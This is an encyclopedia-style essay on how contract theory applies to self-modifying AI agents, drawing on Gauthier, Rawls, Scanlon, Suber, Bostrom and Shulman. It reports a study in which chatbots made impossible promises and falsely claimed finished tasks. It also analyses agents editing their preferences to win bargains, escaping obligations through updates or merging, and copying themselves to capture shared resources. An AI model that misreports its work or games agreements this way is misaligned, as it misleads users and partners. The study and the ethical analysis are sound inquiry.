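Andrew Cohen suggests that weak parties can gain rights through strong ones. In the encyclopedia's example, Bob agrees to a contract with Jane only if she accepts duties to his dog, Rosko. A rival could likewise refuse to lend its lorry unless the program agreed not to harm the people of the town. Julia Tanner objects that Rosko's standing then depends on what Bob happens to care about. If Bob could edit himself, he might delete his affection for the dog and release Jane from her promise. The contract would protect Rosko better if it let only someone else, or nobody, release Jane.

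### Interests that a party can edit

Contractarians usually take each party's interests as given and ask which terms would serve those interests. A party that can rewrite its own interests can therefore manipulate the result. Suppose the program and its rival must divide 100 hours' use of a shared lorry, and neither gets any hours without a deal. They use Gauthier's rule, which here gives each the same proportion of its possible gain.

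| The program's preferences | Hours for the program | Hours for the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Every hour is worth the same | 50 | 50 |
| Hours beyond the first 20 are worth nothing | 17 | 83 |
| Having no deal is as good as having 40 hours | 70 | 30 |

In the second row, the program needs only 20 hours, so it gets 17 and the rival gets 83, which gives each 83% of what it wants. In the third, the program has edited itself not to mind going without a deal. It would refuse anything below 40 hours, so the rule splits only the other 60 equally. A program that wants as many hours as possible should therefore make itself harder to satisfy before it bargains.

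Gauthier's proviso doesn't forbid this edit, because the rival would be no worse off without a deal than before. But if both programs make the edit, each gets 50 hours again.

Rules that add up everyone's satisfaction have a different weakness. Shulman and Bostrom explain that multiplying an agent's utility function by a constant doesn't change its choices, so we can't tell from the numbers alone whether one agent wants something more than another does. A program could multiply its function by ten and claim ten times the weight. Some methods prevent this by giving every agent's preferences equal weight, but Shulman and Bostrom object that a digital thermostat might then count as much as a complex mind. They add that a developer could build a mind whose only desire was that at least fourteen stars exist.

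The parties could instead divide the hours themselves equally, whatever each felt about them, so that a program would gain nothing by editing its preferences. Rawls similarly has his parties compare "primary goods", such as liberties, opportunities and income, which are useful for many different purposes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that contract theories generally have to standardise the parties' interests in some way. However, equal hours might be far from equally useful to agents built for different work. Another option is to judge each party's share by the preferences it had on an agreed date.

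Preferences can also drift after the agreement. Suber calls one form of this "desire surfing". A machine that wants A edits itself to get it, and the edit happens to make it want B. It then edits itself to get B and comes to want C. In one of his cases, a machine sets out to become less self-absorbed and ends up willing to pursue its own ends through violence. If somebody else had made it vile and made it like being vile, they would have done it a terrible wrong, but the machine consented to every step before taking it.

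Suber doesn't think the first self's horror is enough to justify stopping such a machine when it harms only itself. Many sensible adults have become people their younger selves would have deplored, and are glad they did. He allows that consent may be invalid if it comes from a desire the machine acquired through a botched edit. He also thinks others may intervene when the new desires threaten people who haven't agreed to the risk.

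A partner waiting for a lorry has such a stake, and it never consented to the program's edits. The contract could require the program to get the partner's agreement before changing any preference that affects performance. Suber mentions edits that expire after a set time and "living wills" that authorise others to restore a machine from a back-up. He proposes them to protect the machine from itself, but partners could also write them into a contract, so that the version that signed would be back in place before Friday.

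Some contract theorists already recommend planning for partners who care only about themselves. Their critics reply that people who trust each other would find the resulting rules silly and wasteful. Self-modification strengthens the case for caution, because a partner who is trustworthy today could rewrite itself to be selfish next week.

Hobbes held that nobody can give up the right to resist a violent attack. He argued that people act voluntarily only for some good to themselves, so anyone who seems to surrender this right can't have understood what they were saying. But a program could understand what it was surrendering and still edit itself to welcome the attack. Bostrom and Shulman worry that consent could be engineered, and that an unusually compliant AI could copy itself until it forms a huge exploited underclass. They conclude that informed consent doesn't reliably protect even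 AIs as capable as an adult human. A fair contract would then need some protections that no party could waive.

### One lasting person per party

Human contracts also assume that the person who makes a promise will still be there to keep it. Some existing AI agents make promises that nothing will carry out. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, studied chatbots that say "I'll remind you tomorrow" although they run only when the user writes to them. Whether such a promise is empty depends on the tools and settings the agent has when it makes the promise, so people can find out without waiting until tomorrow.

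Tang and colleagues wrote or collected 293 requests for later action, such as a reminder to pay the rent. When four small language models had no tools and no information about when they would run, 45.9% of their replies failed. The models promised something impossible in 37.2% of replies and claimed to have already done the task in 8.7%. The automatic grader was too strict, but after correcting for its false alarms, the researchers put the failure rate at 31.5% or more. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much more capable model, failed only 4.4% of the time, though it was also the grader.

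Telling the small models that they couldn't act between messages cut their failures to 25.0%. When they had a scheduling tool, a similar description made no difference, and they still promised some reminders without setting them. These models weren't editing themselves, and the study doesn't show that they meant to deceive. A self-modifying program could make an equally empty promise if its owner was going to replace it on Wednesday. Tang and colleagues count a promise as "anchored" only if the agent uses a suitable tool in the same turn, such as a reminder scheduler. A partner could likewise insist that the program book the lorry and driver before it agrees.

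Shulman and Bostrom expect strong economic pressure to replace digital minds often. A new version of a program can take over at once, without the years a human needs to grow up. If obligations ended with the version that accepted them, a firm could cancel its debts by installing an update. A contract should therefore bind both the firm and whatever program runs its business.

When an agent copies itself, one promise can end up with too many promisors. If a program promises a rival one lorry and then makes three copies of itself, each copy remembers making the promise, but the rival is still owed only one lorry. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that related copies might share responsibilities, just as we hold people responsible for what their earlier selves did. They add that two copies may be more alike than a person is to herself decades later. The copies could then owe one lorry between them,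 and the rival could demand it from any of them.

The copies may also disagree. Suber imagines Hal 1.0, which makes an edited copy of itself, Hal 1.1. Each may want to erase the other and decide what "Hal" will be. If Hal 1.0 made the agreement and Hal 1.1 asks to change it, the other party needs to know which of them has the authority to change it.

Equal shares are especially easy to exploit by making copies of oneself. Suppose a fund pays 1,000 euros a week, divided equally among 100 parties, so each gets 10. If one party doubles its number of copies every week, it has 1,024 after ten weeks. Each recipient then gets about 0.89 euros, and the copies together collect about 912. Bostrom and Shulman argue that elections have the same problem, so if people can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, we must either regulate the creation of such minds or change the rule of one person,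 one vote.

Whether this is unfair depends partly on whether a thousand copies count as one claimant with a very large claim or a thousand claimants with ordinary ones. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the old one. They list rapid copying as one way to produce "super-beneficiaries", beings that get far more well-being from resources than humans do. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that this confuses an individual that benefits enormously with a large group whose members each benefit normally.

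The fund could give each original party one share and let its copies divide it. In the example, each copy would get about a cent. That seems fair to copies whose original chose to make them, since they remember making the choice. But the rule would be harsh on copies made by a thief, and it would give one mind a thousandth of an identical mind's income because the two came into existence differently. Bostrom and Shulman hold that minds with the same functions and experiences have the same moral status however they came to exist, but they allow that the law might limit the political power of illegally made copies, to discourage people from making more.

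A similar question arises if the program merges with its rival on Thursday. It would then owe the lorry to itself, and could perhaps release itself from the obligation. That would harm nobody if the two were the only parties. But if the rival had promised a third firm the lorry once it was returned, the merged program should inherit that promise, because otherwise merging would be another way to escape an obligation.

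### Strains of commitment

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls's parties must agree in good faith on principles they will live under for the rest of their lives. He argues that they therefore shouldn't accept principles they might be unable to keep. He calls this difficulty the strains of commitment and uses it against utilitarianism, which recommends whatever produces the most well-being in total or on average. Utilitarianism could require some people to accept much worse lives because others would gain more. Rawls thinks this demand is extreme, and that few people could honestly promise to meet it without knowing where they would end up.

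Suppose ten agents can choose between two rules. The first gives each of them 10. The second gives nine of them 12 and the tenth only 1, and a utilitarian would choose it because it raises the total from 100 to 109. A human in the tenth position would probably come to resent the rule and stop cooperating, but a program could edit itself to be content with 1. The program could therefore promise in good faith to keep either rule, so Rawls's argument that people could not make such a promise no longer counts against the second.

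However, the agents choose before any of them edits itself. Like the realistic chess program, each judges its future by its present preferences, so being happy with 1 later doesn't make tenth place any better now. Rawls also argues that someone who doesn't know their chances of ending up in tenth place shouldn't gamble their whole life on avoiding it, and this argument doesn't depend on whether people could keep their word. He gives great importance to self-respect, too. If an agent could accept tenth place only by deleting its belief that its life matters as much as the others', it has a reason to refuse both the rule and the edit.

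Self-editing creates a further problem for utilitarians. If the tenth agent became as satisfied with 1 as the others are with 12, total satisfaction would rise to the equivalent of 120. If it became equally satisfied with nothing, the others could have its 1 as well. If only satisfaction counts, it would be right to make some agents very easy to please and give their resources to everyone else.

Self-modification can also increase what morality demands of the strong. People often reject very demanding moral principles, such as giving away most of what they own, because hardly anyone could live by them. A powerful program couldn't use this excuse if it could edit itself to find generosity easy. The strains of commitment limit what can be demanded of comfortable people as well as poor ones, and self-modification could remove both limits.

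The ability to rewrite agents could also make contract theory too easy to satisfy. An imagined agreement matters only to people who can share the reasons for it, but a government that could edit its citizens might choose almost any principle and then make them share the reasons for it. To prevent this, contract theorists would have to judge principles by what the citizens could accept before they were edited.

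### Scanlon's test when burdens are editable

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. We decide whether someone could reasonably reject a principle by comparing the burden it places on them with the burdens the alternatives place on others, not by asking what people would choose from behind a veil of ignorance. A severe burden on one person can therefore be a decisive objection, even if many others would each gain a little.

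Suppose a principle lets firms erase their programs' memories every night to save storage. A program objects, and its firm tells it to edit itself so that it doesn't mind. The edit removes the objection if a burden is only something an agent dislikes. But Scanlon asks what reasons anyone in that position would have, not how one individual feels. After the edit, the program would still lose everything it had learned and everyone it had come to know. It could therefore have a reason to reject the principle, unless Humeans are right that its reasons depend on what it wants.

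The option of editing can still weaken some complaints. If a harmless pill cured nut allergies, an allergic passenger would have less reason to demand that nobody eat nuts on an aeroplane. If the pill also destroyed her love of music, she could reasonably refuse it. The edit is a burden, so under Scanlon's test we have to compare it with the burden on others of changing their behaviour. A program might reasonably be required to delete a dislike of the colour of its rival's lorries, but not its memories or friendships. A rule that anyone who minds a harm must edit themselves would fail the test, because it would let the strong do as they liked and leave the victims to adapt.

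The hardest case is a mind that had no objection in the first place. A developer could build a program that was content from the start to lose its memory every night, so no earlier self would have lost anything it valued. Bostrom and Shulman don't think designing an AI's motivations is generally wrong. They say that AIs able to judge their own creation should be likely to approve of it, but that we should also avoid creating minds likely to be miserable, even if those minds would approve. Approval therefore can't be the only test. Scanlon's theory would need an account of what is bad for such a mind that doesn't depend on what it objects to, and Bostrom and Shulman caution that what is good for an AI may be very different from what is good for us.

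*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* offers its propositions very tentatively. *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* criticises the list as too conservative and too human-centred, like an attempt to stretch the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to fit new circumstances. The criticism is strongest where the propositions assume countable individuals, as in voting. It is weaker against the advice to avoid creating misery, which doesn't depend on how many persons a set of copies contains.

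### Human and self-modifying parties compared

| | Human parties | Self-modifying parties |
|---|---|---|
| Source of compliance | Penalties, reputation, conscience and mutual need | Penalties that editing can't cancel, preferences the agent wants to keep, or barriers it can't rewrite |
| Evidence of trustworthiness | Past conduct and emotions that are hard to fake | Code that others can inspect, and limits on later edits; past conduct counts for less after a change |
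| Stability of interests | Interests change slowly, so a contract can usually take them as given | Interests can change in a moment, so the contract has to fix a date for judging them or divide resources instead |
| Identity | One person makes the promise and is normally there to keep it | Copies, replacements and merged agents may all have a claim or a debt, so the contract has to say who inherits it |
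| Standing of the weak | Rough equality protects many people, and the concern of others protects some of the rest | Strong agents can outgrow the need to bargain and delete their concern, so the weak need terms agreed early or duties that don't depend on bargaining power |
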